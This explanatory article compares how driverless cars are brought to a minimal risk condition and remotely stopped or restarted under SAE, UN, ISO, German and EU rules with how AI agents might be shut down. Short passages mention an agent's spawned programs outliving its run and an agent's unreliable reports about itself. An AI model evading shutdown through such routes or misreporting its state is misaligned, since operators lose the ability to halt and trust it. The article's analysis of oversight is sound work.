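# Stopping Driverless Cars and Stopping AI Agents: Minimal Risk Conditions and Remote Stops as a Model for AI Shutdown

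## What a driverless car does when it cannot go on

A driverless car, in which hardware and software do all of the driving, can break down, lose a sensor or run into weather it cannot handle, and there may be nobody on board who can take the wheel. Engineers and regulators have had to decide what the car must do when it cannot or should not continue, who may stop it remotely, and when it may start again. People who run AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision) now face similar questions. They can use the rules for cars as an example, though it is not obvious how much of it applies to AI agents.

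*Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British Standards Institution's vocabulary for automated vehicles, gives two examples of how a vehicle might stop when a sensor is faulty. On a motorway, a car with a minor sensor fault moves to the hard shoulder, slows gently to a stop and turns on its hazard lights. In a city, a low-speed shuttle with a damaged forward lidar, the laser sensor that measures distances ahead, might stop immediately.

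The difference comes mostly from the other traffic. A car stopped in a motorway lane has vehicles approaching from behind at high speed. Traffic behind the shuttle is slow, and the danger is in front, where a pedestrian may be crossing in the area the shuttle can no longer scan. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), the hard shoulder usually carries the least risk, a stop in a motorway lane usually does not count as safe, and a stop in lane is less risky in town than on a highway. The best place to stop on a motorway can also depend on the damage, because a faulty car that tries to reach the shoulder may swerve the other way and stop somewhere worse. BSI's two examples differ in the gravity of the fault as well as the road, so they don't show the effect of the road alone.

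### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. SAE is an association of engineers, and J3016 is a voluntary document that classifies systems but sets no requirements for them. SAE first published it in January 2014 and last revised it in April 2021. Work on a successor to the version published jointly with ISO, under the same title, began in August 2023. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues argue in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (2026) that the taxonomy should be updated to make it clearer, but they concede that a clearly better one is hard to propose.

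An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. The task includes steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and reacting to them, planning maneuvers and signaling. It does not include choosing the destination or the time of travel. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions the system is designed for, such as kinds of road, weather, area, speed and time of day. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. It can be unclear when a system has left its domain. For example, a system that needs visible lane lines may continue across a short stretch of worn paint by relying on its map or the car ahead, and request help only if the lines stay hidden.

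Fallback is what the person or the system does after a relevant failure or when the vehicle leaves its operational design domain. SAE treats fallback as a separate ability from driving. A system may drive well in heavy traffic and still be unable to cope with losing its radar.

A fallback usually ends in a minimal risk condition. SAE defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a person or the system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when its trip "cannot or should not be continued". The requirement to stop is fairly recent. The 2018 definition, which the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) reproduces, referred only to "a condition". Despite the name, SAE's definition requires reducing the risk but not minimising it. BSI made similar changes in 2020, replacing its January definition, a state in which the likelihood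 of a collision "is minimised", with a stopped condition that reduces the risk by June. The United Nations rules of 2026 also change the name, to "mitigated risk condition".

In March 2022, BSI also replaced "crash" with "collision or other loss". SAE's definition still mentions only crashes. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) illustrate why this matters with driverless taxis in San Francisco that stopped moving to avoid a crash and delayed emergency crews. Such a car meets SAE's definition even though it increases the danger to people elsewhere.

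*Intelligent transport systems* (2024), from the international standards body ISO, defines the driving that leads to the stop, which has no entry in J3016. It calls this a minimal risk maneuver (MRM), the maneuver by which an automated driving system reaches the minimal risk condition during fallback. ISO wants the safest achievable stop, which is often not the quickest, and accepts that the car may break a traffic rule on the way, for instance by stopping in its lane. Once the maneuver has begun, the system cannot return to normal driving by itself. ISO distinguishes stops on the shoulder from stops in the traffic lane, which can be either straight stops or in-lane stops. In an in-lane stop, the car also keeps to its lane as it brakes.

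*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) does not count braking as a minimal risk maneuver if the car has not assessed its surroundings. Such braking may still end in a minimal risk condition, as any other maneuver may.

### Who performs the fallback

J3016 sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Levels 0 to 2, a person is driving, however much the car helps. From Level 3 upward, the automated driving system does all of the driving while it is on. The main difference between Levels 3 and 4 is who responds when something goes wrong.

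At Level 3, a person takes over when the system cannot go on. This "fallback-ready user" need not watch the road but must be able to respond to a transition demand, the system's request that the person take over (SAE calls it a "request to intervene"). The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after making the request. SAE also expects the person to notice an obvious failure, such as a burst tire, without a prompt. The person then decides what to do. If the car still works, they may drive on, and the car does not enter a minimal risk condition.

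At Level 4, the system must perform the fallback itself and reach a minimal risk condition if nobody takes over. If a passenger sleeps through the end of the motorway, for example, the car must bring itself to a stop. Unlike Level 4, Level 5 has no limited operational design domain, but a Level 5 car still pulls over and waits in conditions where a competent human driver could not continue, such as a white-out or a flooded road.

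The maker of a Level 4 feature promises that the car can do this every time without a person's help. A feature that pulls onto the shoulder whenever it finds a free one is still Level 3 if it needs a person in the remaining cases. SAE adds that no set of tests can establish a feature's level, because the level describes what the manufacturer designed the feature to do.

As a further layer below the fallback, a vehicle may have a "failure mitigation strategy", a function outside the automated driving system that brings the car to a controlled stop in its path if the Level 3 user never responds or a catastrophe disables the system altogether. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, an industry group, distinguishes this from a minimal risk condition, although both can leave the car stationary in its lane. If an axle breaks and a working system commands a stop in the lane, the result is a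 minimal risk condition. If an insect swarm blinds several sensors at once, or the backup battery runs out after the main supply has failed, the consortium classes the stop as failure mitigation.

### Stopping on failure, or keeping enough to drive on

Engineers call a design fail-safe if a failure sends the machine into a safe state and ends its task. For example, an elevator's brakes clamp onto the rails when it falls too fast. For cars, the review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) formalizes this requirement. For any fault, there is a set of states $\mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}}$ in which the car is safe, and inside it a smaller set $\mathcal{X}_{\text{MRC}}$ of minimal risk conditions. The controller must bring the car into $\mathcal{X}_{\text{MRC}}$ within a finite time while keeping it in $\mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}}$. One method is to check, while the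 car is driving, that a path to a safe state still exists within a fixed horizon.

The second half of that requirement is the hard one because a braking car, unlike an elevator in its shaft, has other people around it. According to the review, the fail-safe maneuver may itself cause a collision if those people do not behave as the planner assumed. The approach also assumes that less motion means less risk, an assumption that *When Stopping Fails* (2026) attributes to the minimal risk condition in general.

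A fail-operational design keeps enough of the car working after a failure for it to reach a good stopping place. SAE's examples illustrate this without using the term. One car loses its main electrical supply and uses a backup source to reach a minimal risk condition. Another loses a computing module and switches to a spare. In a third, a faulty brake caliper pulls the car to the left, so the system corrects the steering and continues in a restricted "limp-home mode" until it can stop. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) applies the idea to perception. Monitors look for signs that the system is no longer interpreting its surroundings correctly, then trigger a reconfiguration or a reduced driving mode in which the car can carry out its minimal risk maneuver. There are many intermediate states between full function and none, and *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*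 (2026) makes this point about behavior after faults in general.

Duplicate parts cost money and add weight, and backup power can run out. The consortium describes a car that loses its primary power in stop-and-go traffic and uses up its reserve before it can reach the side of the road. It therefore recommends that a car always keep the means for a controlled stop, even while it attempts something better. A car that can travel at about 120 kilometers per hour should hold back enough power to brake from that speed, and whatever keeps it stationary afterward should need no power. A sensible Level 4 car combines the two designs by driving on with what it has left while reserving what it needs for a controlled stop.

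### Four ways for a person to step in

So far the car has acted on its own. People can also intervene, and everyday talk of "taking control" runs together four different things.

The first is an emergency stop button or lever inside the car. SAE treats a passenger's use of it as a demand that the automated driving system carries out, either by reaching a minimal risk condition, if there is a shoulder to use, or by stopping in its path. In 2019 the consortium, working from the earlier edition of J3016, took a stricter view. It held that nothing has failed when a passenger sees smoke in the cabin and presses the button, so the stop is not a fallback and its result is not a minimal risk condition. The 2021 text allows the opposite reading.

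In remote assistance, a person at a distance gives the car information or advice so that it can continue its trip. In SAE's example, a car has stopped in front of an object that appears too large to drive over. The assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The driving system still does all of the driving, even when the assistant draws a new path around a construction site.

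In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time and can overrule the system. SAE does not count this as driving automation. Remote driving can follow a minimal risk condition. In one example, a delivery vehicle on a closed campus parks at the roadside after a failure, and a remote driver brings it back to the yard. Many writers call this "teleoperation", a word SAE avoids because its meaning varies widely in the literature.

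A remote stop is a command from outside the vehicle that ends its trip or switches off its automated driving. J3016 has no term for it. The closest entry in its table of roles allows a passenger or a dispatcher, the person who puts the car into service, to ask a Level 4 or 5 system to disengage. The system may delay, and disengages only once it has reached a minimal risk condition or a driver has taken over. A Level 3 system disengages immediately on request because someone is sitting ready to drive. SAE explains the delay with the example of a convoy of cars traveling fast and close together, where a human could not safely take over, so the system first maneuvers its car out of the convoy. Under J3016, then, a system told to switch off with nobody at the wheel must keep working until it has finished safely. National law determines who may give such commands remotely and what they must check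 first.

### What a car can reach and what it should reach

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar whose work SAE cites in J3016, thinks the definition of the minimal risk condition is ambiguous. In a piece for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, he cites SAE's note that the form of the condition will vary with the failure, the operational design domain and the circumstances. Read literally, this makes the minimal risk condition whatever state the particular system can still reach. But people also use the term for a state that the car ought to reach, so Walker Smith proposes a name for each. The attainable condition is the one the car can achieve given the limits of its driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The expected condition takes account of the vehicle and the surroundings but ignores any limits of the driving system.

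He gives three examples of cars that stop in a live lane. The first has a broken driveshaft in heavy traffic and cannot reach the shoulder. The second is on a narrow road that a blizzard has closed to everyone. In both cases, stopping in the lane is both the attainable and the expected condition, because a perfect driving system could have done no better. The third car has hit a deer and lost critical sensors, so it cannot detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, but the car itself could still have rolled to the shoulder, so the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder. The driving system has failed, though in a way that engineers could foresee and perhaps accept.

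Walker Smith's main argument for the split is that the definition of Level 4 is circular without it. If the minimal risk condition is whatever the system can achieve, every system that stops achieves it. A feature that can only stop in its lane, long the standard example of Level 3, would then be Level 4, and Level 3 would disappear. Two notes in J3016 support him. One implies that a Level 3 feature with no shoulder available has not reached a minimal risk condition automatically, while the other allows a Level 4 system to reach one by stopping in its current path.

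If the expected condition is the minimum standard, the car must stop outside an active lane unless the vehicle or the surroundings prevent it. A poor design no longer lowers that standard, so a car without adequate backup power is held to the same stop as a car that has it. A car whose sensors have failed should still do the least dangerous thing it can, which may mean not trying to reach the shoulder, and the result is judged against the expected condition. If BSI's shuttle halts in a traffic lane because its own lidar is damaged, when the vehicle could otherwise have reached the curb, it has reached only the attainable condition. BSI nevertheless gives this halt as an example of a minimal risk condition, without qualification.

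The weak point, as Walker Smith admits, is the boundary between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle. A brake actuator might belong to either, and the two may be hard to separate in a car designed for automation from the start. He replies that J3016 already depends on the same boundary when it assigns failure mitigation to the vehicle and fallback to the driving system. That seems right, but it doesn't show that anyone has solved the difficulty.

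### Software agents and shutdown

A software agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as code, accounts and websites. An agent asked to arrange a conference might spend several days comparing venues, writing to hotels, paying a deposit and waiting for replies. "Shutdown" can mean several things for such an agent, none of which recovers the deposit. Its operator can pause the run and keep its notes to resume later, or end the run for good. The operator can also cut off the agent's access to the mailbox and the bank account while the model keeps computing. If the agent has started other programs or agents, those may continue after its own run ends. The company that provides the model can halt every run at once or withdraw the model from all users, including those whose agents were working properly.

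## The United Nations rules: how a car must bring itself to a stop

UN Regulation No. 157 has set international rules for how a car must stop itself since January 2021. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which do all the driving on motorways while a person sits belted in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157* lists 57 parties to it. The regulation comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose forum on vehicle regulations also includes Japan, China and the United States. The first version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. A June 2022 amendment, UNECE's *UN R157* (2022), raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes.

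The amended text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), took effect on 4 January 2023. It divides the stop into stages and specifies numbers for most of them.

### From the warning to the standstill

The sequence normally begins with a transition demand, the system's request that the driver take over. For a planned handover, such as at a motorway exit, the system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before the exit even if the driver never responds. For roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a failure, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. The driver can also trigger a demand by unbuckling the seat belt or leaving the seat for more than a second. The system must also have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the past 30 seconds. If it hasn't, for example because the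 driver is asleep, it warns the driver and issues the demand after at most 15 seconds of warning.

The system keeps driving while it waits for the driver to respond. It may slow down, but it must not stop unless the situation requires it, such as when something blocks the road. Any film or game on the car's own screens must shut off at once. Within four seconds, the warning must become stronger and include a signal the driver can feel.

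If the driver still does not take over, the car begins its minimal risk maneuver (the regulation calls it a "minimum risk manoeuvre") no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. The paragraph on timing sets no deadline for starting it, so the ten seconds only guarantee the driver time to respond. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power or a brake fault, the car may start the maneuver immediately.

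The hazard lights come on when the minimal risk maneuver begins. During the maneuver, the system must aim to brake at no more than 4.0 m/s². It may brake harder for a very short time to jolt the driver into responding, or after a severe failure. For comparison, the regulation classes braking above 5.0 m/s² as an emergency maneuver, which is a response to an imminent collision.

The car must stop in the place that offers "the greatest minimisation of risk achievable under the given circumstances", which expressly include failures of the system itself. This is close to what Walker Smith calls the attainable condition, since a car that has lost its side sensors has to do only what a car without side sensors can do. But the regulation also sets a minimum standard for the design. A manufacturer may offer speeds above 60 km/h only if the system can change lanes during the maneuver, so if the driver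 is unresponsive but the system is working properly, such a car should be able to reach the hard shoulder when there is one.

To get there, the car may impose more on other traffic than it could in an ordinary lane change. It should not make an approaching vehicle brake at more than 3.7 m/s², compared with the usual limit of 3.0. When it moves toward the shoulder or a slower lane, the gap to that vehicle may shrink to half a second of travel instead of the normal full second. It must usually wait three seconds before starting to change lanes, and it switches from hazard lights to indicators while it does so. If the shoulder is too narrow, the car may stop on the line. The drafters evidently thought a better place to stop was worth a somewhat riskier lane change.

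### How far the car travels first

Suppose that the car holds a constant speed $v$ for the ten seconds and then brakes steadily at $a = 4$ m/s². With $v$ in meters per second, the distance and time from the transition demand to the standstill are

$$d = 10v + \frac{v^2}{2a}, \qquad t = 10 + \frac{v}{a}.$$

| Speed | Distance while waiting | Distance while braking | Total distance | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
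| 60 km/h | 166.7 m | 34.7 m | 201.4 m | 14.2 s |
| 130 km/h | 361.1 m | 163.0 m | 524.1 m | 19.0 s |

The car covers most of the distance before it starts to brake, 83% of it at 60 km/h and 69% at 130 km/h. The actual totals could be lower, because the car may slow down while it waits, or much higher if it brakes more gently. Braking at 2 m/s² from 130 km/h would bring the total to about 687 meters and 28 seconds. A car that skips the wait after a severe failure and brakes at 4 m/s² from the same speed needs only 163 meters and 9 seconds.

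A car that has signaled for help at 130 km/h may drive itself for another half a kilometer. This is reasonable only if the system can still drive, so the regulation drops the wait for severe failures. An operator could give a software agent similar notice to finish a step or hand over its work. But the delay would not be justified if the operator were stopping the agent because they no longer trusted what it would do next.

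### After the car has stopped

At the end of the maneuver, the system must switch itself off. The hazard lights stay on until someone turns them off, and the car may not move away without manual input. Nobody can reactivate the automated driving until the engine has been restarted.

The rule is different for a car that has braked hard to avoid a collision. Once the danger has passed, the system continues to operate, and the car may drive off again by itself. Whether a car may restart by itself thus depends on why it stopped. Braking for a fallen load is part of the system's normal operation, whereas a car performs a minimal risk maneuver because the system could not continue or the driver did not respond.

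Restarting the engine is easy, and the regulation does not require the driver to find out what went wrong. However, the system will activate only if it passes its own check, it finds no failure that affects safe operation, and the driver is belted and available. These rules assume that somebody is in the driver's seat. German and EU law have had to settle who may restart a car without a driver.

### Types of stop

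Regulation No. 157 does not specify how the car should brake and steer. ISO's 2024 standard on minimal risk maneuvers, ISO 23793-1, covers this in more detail for light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5.

In a straight stop (ISO type 1), the system must keep the car stable but does not have to follow the lane, so this type suits a car that can no longer detect its lane. On a bend, such a car could presumably end up partly in the next lane. In an in-lane stop (type 2), the car may move sideways only within a set tolerance. A stop on the shoulder is the hardest for a damaged car, because the car has to detect what is beside and behind it.

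The framework also allows a car to switch from one type of stop to another during the maneuver. For example, a car might begin an in-lane stop, lose the sensor it was using to follow the lane, and then only be able to make a straight stop. Collision avoidance runs separately and in parallel, so the car should still react to an obstacle while stopping.

This first part of the standard has detailed requirements and tests only for types 1 and 2. The tests cover the basic maneuver and a human taking over partway through. A lane-keeping car approved for 130 km/h must also be able to change lanes, which goes beyond those two types. The standard also leaves out how a system should detect a failure and decide to begin a maneuver because, according to ISO, the industry does not generally agree on how to classify the causes.

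### The rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum adopted rules for automated driving systems in general, including those with no driver at all. The rules were issued as two texts with largely the same technical content, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, because each belongs to a different treaty. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an overview by a supplier of vehicle security software, explains that Regulation No. 185 follows the 1958 Agreement, under which one country's authority approves a type of vehicle and the other parties recognize the approval, while countries adopt the Global Technical Regulation through their own law under the 1998 Agreement. The United States is a party to the 1998 Agreement and lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A party that decides it cannot adopt the Global Technical Regulation must give its reasons in writing,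 according to the American road safety agency's notice, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley Austin, predicted that the United States would almost certainly not write the text into its own regulations.

Both texts distinguish two kinds of automated driving feature. An ADSF-1 feature needs a fallback user, and the system must verify that this person is ready before it hands over control. If there is no such person or they do not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition. An ADSF-2 feature is designed to work without a fallback user. This roughly matches SAE's distinction between Levels 3 and 4.

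The new rules differ from Regulation No. 157 mainly in how a manufacturer shows that its car is safe enough. They depend on a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must also run an audited safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and monitor their vehicles after sale. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on these measures than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Sidley quotes an example of the resulting performance requirements: "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision".

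For stopping, the manufacturer must therefore describe how each feature responds to failures and justify that description. According to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a list of late amendments to the Global Technical Regulation, the description must cover fallback, redundancy and any driving functions the system gives up after a failure. The old limit of 4 m/s² still appears in an annex table on fallback. In May 2026, the drafters removed the brackets that had marked the figure as provisional, and the June amendments revised the table's wording on deceleration again.

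The rules do not prescribe how a car reaches its mitigated risk condition or what that condition looks like. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the proposed guidance to accompany them, describes the expected result as a car fully stopped with its parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. It lists stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot as possible outcomes. The guidance is still a draft, and UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) schedules its possible adoption for the March 2027 session. The guidance cannot add obligations to the regulations.

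The rules have thus replaced a fixed sequence with an argument that an assessor must judge. A fixed sequence would be hard to write for everything that Regulation No. 185 covers, from small four-wheelers to buses and heavy trucks, on whatever roads the manufacturer chooses. The drawback is that much more depends on the assessor. Anyone with a stopwatch and an accelerometer can check whether a car waited ten seconds and braked at 4 m/s², but it takes expertise to judge whether a manufacturer tested its fallback in enough situations.

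One question about stopping was still open when the rules passed. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), submitted on 26 April, objected to a draft explanation that would let features without a fallback user meet a lower standard for the final stop. It argued that features with and without a fallback user must both aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules when they leave their operational design domain. Four days later, another paper said that the group had not fully explored how fallback would differ between the two. It recommended leaving the explanation out until the next phase of work, according to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks the negotiations.

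### Why "mitigated"?

The drafters had argued before over whether to call the maneuver "minimal risk" or "minimum risk". In February 2020, the expert group on functional requirements preferred "minimal" because such a maneuver "responds to road conditions and best available solutions", according to UNECE's *FRAV status report* (2020). "Minimum" would suggest a fixed lowest level of risk that every car has to reach.

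In May 2026, the drafters replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in the annex tables where the old term had survived. The published summaries of these changes do not explain the choice of "mitigated". The most likely reason is that it is a weaker claim. It means only that the car has reduced the risk, which can be true of a stop in a live lane, whereas "minimal" suggests that the car could not have done better. The weaker term also fits rules that leave the final state open.

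The term is not universal. China published its own mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems on 30 July 2026, five weeks after the UN vote. A GlobalAutoRegs entry describing the standard still uses "minimum risk maneuver" and "minimum risk condition". The standard, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, requires a Level 3 system to be able to change lanes during the maneuver.

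### A stop in a bad place

The new wording matters most for what manufacturers must report once their cars are on the road. One reportable event is an "ADS failure to achieve a mitigated risk condition when necessary". In *ADS* (2026), also dated 26 April, SAE proposed changes to the guidance on this item because, it said, the regulation does not require a report when a car achieves the condition in an unsafe place, or when conflicts with other traffic arise in the process. SAE added that the regulation does not define an unsafe stop location.

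None of the amendments listed for May and June 2026 concerns this item, and the item's wording supports SAE. If stopping in the lane can be a mitigated risk condition, then a car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway with its parking brake on has achieved one, and has not failed in the sense of this item.

Other provisions might still apply to such a stop. A collision would probably count as a separate event, since some of the rules' reporting thresholds depend on whether an impact triggers the vehicle's crash recorder. A pattern of bad stops could count as a performance issue that presents an unreasonable risk, although SAE wanted the guidance to make this depend on an analysis of frequency and severity. The rules also forbid unreasonable disruption of traffic, but the British proposal on that point deals with ordinary situations in which other drivers have to adjust, such as a car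 joining from a ramp or waiting to turn. It does not discuss a car that has broken down in its lane.

SAE has a point about definitions, because manufacturers cannot reliably report "unsafe" places without a definition of them. But a reporting rule could avoid the word by using the places where Regulation No. 157 already says a car might stop: an emergency lane, a hard shoulder, the side of the road, the slowest lane or the car's own lane. Manufacturers could report where each car stopped and how fast the surrounding traffic was moving, and the authorities could judge whether the stop was safe.

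### Is a stopped car a safe car?

The risk to a stationary car depends heavily on how fast others approach it. The hardest braking that Regulation No. 157 normally lets a car impose on an approaching vehicle by changing lanes during a minimal risk maneuver is 3.7 m/s². A driver braking at that rate needs about 38 meters to stop from 60 km/h and about 176 meters from 130 km/h. Neither figure includes the distance covered before the driver notices that the car ahead is not moving. Hazard lights help if the driver can see them from that far away, which may not be the case around a bend or in heavy rain. Consistent with this, the regulation accepts systems that can stop only in their own lane for speeds up to 60 km/h, and requires the ability to change lanes above that.

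The calculation shows that stopping in a fast lane is dangerous, but not whether it is more dangerous than driving on. A car that has lost one of several cameras might be safer continuing slowly to the next exit, but a car that can no longer detect what is ahead probably should not continue. To compare the risks, regulators would need the number of collisions per stop, broken down by where the car stopped, how long it stood there and how fast the traffic was moving. A count of collisions with stationary cars is not enough, because it leaves out stops that did not lead to a collision. If SAE's reading is right, manufacturers need not report those stops, so the new rules may not produce the data needed to test the assumption behind them.

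A car that has stopped in a bad place may also have to move again. The British draft guidance on instructions from police and other road safety agents gives "move out of way" as an example and suggests that a manufacturer could meet this requirement by remote intervention or by letting the officer drive. But the expert group lists remote assistance among the subjects that the first version of the rules does not address, and in-service monitoring and reporting among the provisions to improve. According to the group's new mandate, as summarized on GlobalAutoRegs, final proposals to amend the two regulations are due by January 2029.

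## German and EU law: a distant person who can stop the car and restart it

In July 2021, Germany added sections 1d to 1l to its Road Traffic Act, giving a person outside the driverless car the job of deciding whether it may move again after a stop. The official text, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909, the date of the original Act), calls this person the *Technische Aufsicht*, or technical supervision, and defines the role by the power to deactivate the car while it is operating and the power to approve maneuvers for it.

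The supervisor must be a natural person, so a company cannot fill the role itself. The supervisor need not watch the car continuously, because the Act requires the car to be able to drive without permanent monitoring. One supervisor can therefore look after several cars, and sections 1d to 1l set no maximum. During trials of new driving functions, however, the supervisor must be on site and monitor the car throughout.

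The ordinance *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2022) requires supervisors to have a degree or a state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering, training from the manufacturer, and a license for the class of vehicle they supervise. A person with more than three penalty points cannot be a supervisor. Supervisors may use helpers who have at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. The helpers train with the manufacturer every year and take a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns.

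The Act also defines the minimal risk condition. Whether the car or the supervisor initiates the stop, the car must stop in the safest place possible and turn on its hazard lights, to ensure the greatest possible safety for the occupants, other road users and third parties, with due regard to the traffic. A car that blocks an ambulance without hitting anything could arguably fail this standard, but not SAE's. But "possible" could refer to either of the conditions Walker Smith distinguishes, the attainable or the expected.

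### How a person approves a maneuver

Suppose a broken-down truck blocks a lane, and the car can pass only by crossing a solid line. The Act requires a car to enter a minimal risk condition if it could continue only by breaking traffic law. The car then sends the supervisor one or more possible maneuvers, with data for judging the situation. The supervisor must approve a maneuver if the data are good enough to assess it and it would not endanger traffic. The car then carries out the maneuver itself, so in SAE's terms this is remote assistance, not remote driving.

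If the car cannot manage the driving task for another reason, the supervisor may specify a maneuver, which the car performs itself. The car must first check the instruction, and if the maneuver would endanger anyone, it must enter a minimal risk condition instead.

The supervisor and the car thus check each other's proposals, but the car cannot block a stop. The supervisor or anyone inside the car can deactivate the automated driving at any time. The car must then bring itself to a minimal risk condition, and its system determines where and how it stops.

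The supervisor's duty to deactivate the car is narrower than the power to do so. They must deactivate it without delay once the car signals that this is necessary. They must also assess the signals the car sends about its own condition and take any measures needed for road safety. Both duties depend on a signal from the car, so they help little if the car doesn't detect its own fault. A similar rule for software agents would be weak where the operator worries that the agent's reports about itself are unreliable.

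### When the radio link fails

The car must keep a sufficiently stable radio link that is protected against intruders. If the link breaks or someone gains unauthorized access to it, the car must enter a minimal risk condition by itself.

A car that loses its link can often still drive well, because the automated driving system doesn't need a supervisor for ordinary traffic. The rule probably exists because nobody outside the car could deactivate it without the link. The drawback is that a gap in coverage can stop a working car, and a network failure can stop many at once and overwhelm their supervisors. The Act does not specify how many seconds without a connection count as a break.

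The ordinance therefore makes coverage a condition of using a road. The car's registered keeper, typically the company that runs it, proposes an operating area and must prove that the supervisor will always be able to deactivate the car and approve maneuvers there. If this is no longer guaranteed, the authority must withdraw its approval of the area. The keeper must also store a record that includes each deactivation and maneuver approval, the commands sent to the car from outside, and the delay and bandwidth of the link. After an accident, the record should show whether the supervisor acted and whether the link was working.

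### Restarting in Germany

Before ending a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must examine what triggered the stop and whether it was necessary, and must document the result. A car without conventional controls may leave the condition only when the supervisor prompts it to. In a car with conventional controls, automated driving must remain unavailable while the equipment it needs is impaired.

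The supervisor can restart the car remotely unless a defect caused the stop. In that case, someone must drive the car manually until the defect has been properly repaired. The ordinance allows a person to do this from outside the car, but only at walking pace and from no more than six meters away. To go faster, the person must sit in the car.

The ordinance makes an exception if the stopped car endangers the safety or flow of traffic. The car then has to leave the road immediately, and neither the prior examination nor the rule on manual driving applies. The supervisor examines the cause afterward from the stored data. The German word for the removal is *Abtransport* ("carrying away"), which suggests a tow truck more than a remote command.

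Another provision requires a car with a defect to reach its minimal risk condition using an emergency driving function, at walking pace and with its hazard lights on. The walking-pace limit does not apply while the car is slowing down from normal speed. The rule seems sensible on a city street, but on a motorway, a car that crawls across two lanes toward the shoulder might be in more danger than one that keeps up some speed until it gets there.

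The ordinance also covers emergency crews who arrive after a crash. The manufacturer's safety concept must show how hazards can be reduced. One listed measure lets crews shut down the automated functions in a way they can recognize, so that the car cannot move by itself while they work.

### The EU regulation

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's rules for approving driverless vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a fixed route, and cars that park themselves. Member states can still regulate how these vehicles operate in traffic. Germany's Act now accepts an EU type-approval in place of a German operating permit, but the car must still meet the Act's technical conditions and have an approved operating area. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's November 2023 text of the Act did not yet accept EU type-approvals in place of the permit.

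The EU counterpart of the German supervisor is the "remote intervention operator". This person may switch the automated driving system (ADS) on or off, restart it, ask for a minimal risk maneuver, or confirm a maneuver that the system proposes while the vehicle is stationary. After a minimal risk maneuver, they may also ask the system to use its remaining abilities to move the vehicle to a better place nearby, at no more than 6 km/h. They may not drive the vehicle themselves. German law always requires a supervisor, but the EU role exists only "where applicable to the ADS safety concept", so a manufacturer could design a vehicle that does not need one.

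*Automated vehicles* quotes the EU rule on restarting, which allows a vehicle to leave its minimal risk condition only after confirmation that "the cause of the MRC is no longer present". The system's own checks "or/and" an operator, on board or remote, can provide that confirmation. Read literally, the rule could allow a car that stopped in thick fog to confirm for itself that the fog had lifted and drive off. German law would require a person to look into the stop first. ISO's standard on minimal risk maneuvers similarly requires human interaction before operation resumes.

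What counts as a cause matters a good deal. If a car stops because a camera failed and the camera then recovers, the system's check may find nothing wrong, even though the camera could fail again a minute later. A person who has to explain the stop, as in Germany, at least has a chance to ask why the camera failed. But the person may know only what the car reports, and then their confirmation adds little.

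The Commission amended these rules in March 2026. Until then, EU law had allowed at most 1,500 registrations a year of each type of driverless vehicle. The amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adds technical requirements for automated valet parking, so that manufacturers can get approval for unlimited numbers of cars with this function. It rewrites several definitions, but not those of the minimal risk condition and the remote intervention operator, and it does not change the technical annex for driverless vehicles in general.

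Switzerland relies more on people at the scene than Germany does. Much as in Germany, a Swiss operator can approve maneuvers that the system proposes, but only a driver on site may move the car out of its minimal risk condition if the system cannot. In the United Kingdom, BSI has published two guides on remote operation. BSI Flex 1886 (2023) covers the vehicle and its systems, and BSI Flex 1887 (2025) covers human factors, including the capabilities that remote operators and their employers should have. Flex 1886 calls for some self-driving ability even in vehicles that a person normally drives remotely, so that they can stop safely if the link fails.

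### What to do with a stopped car

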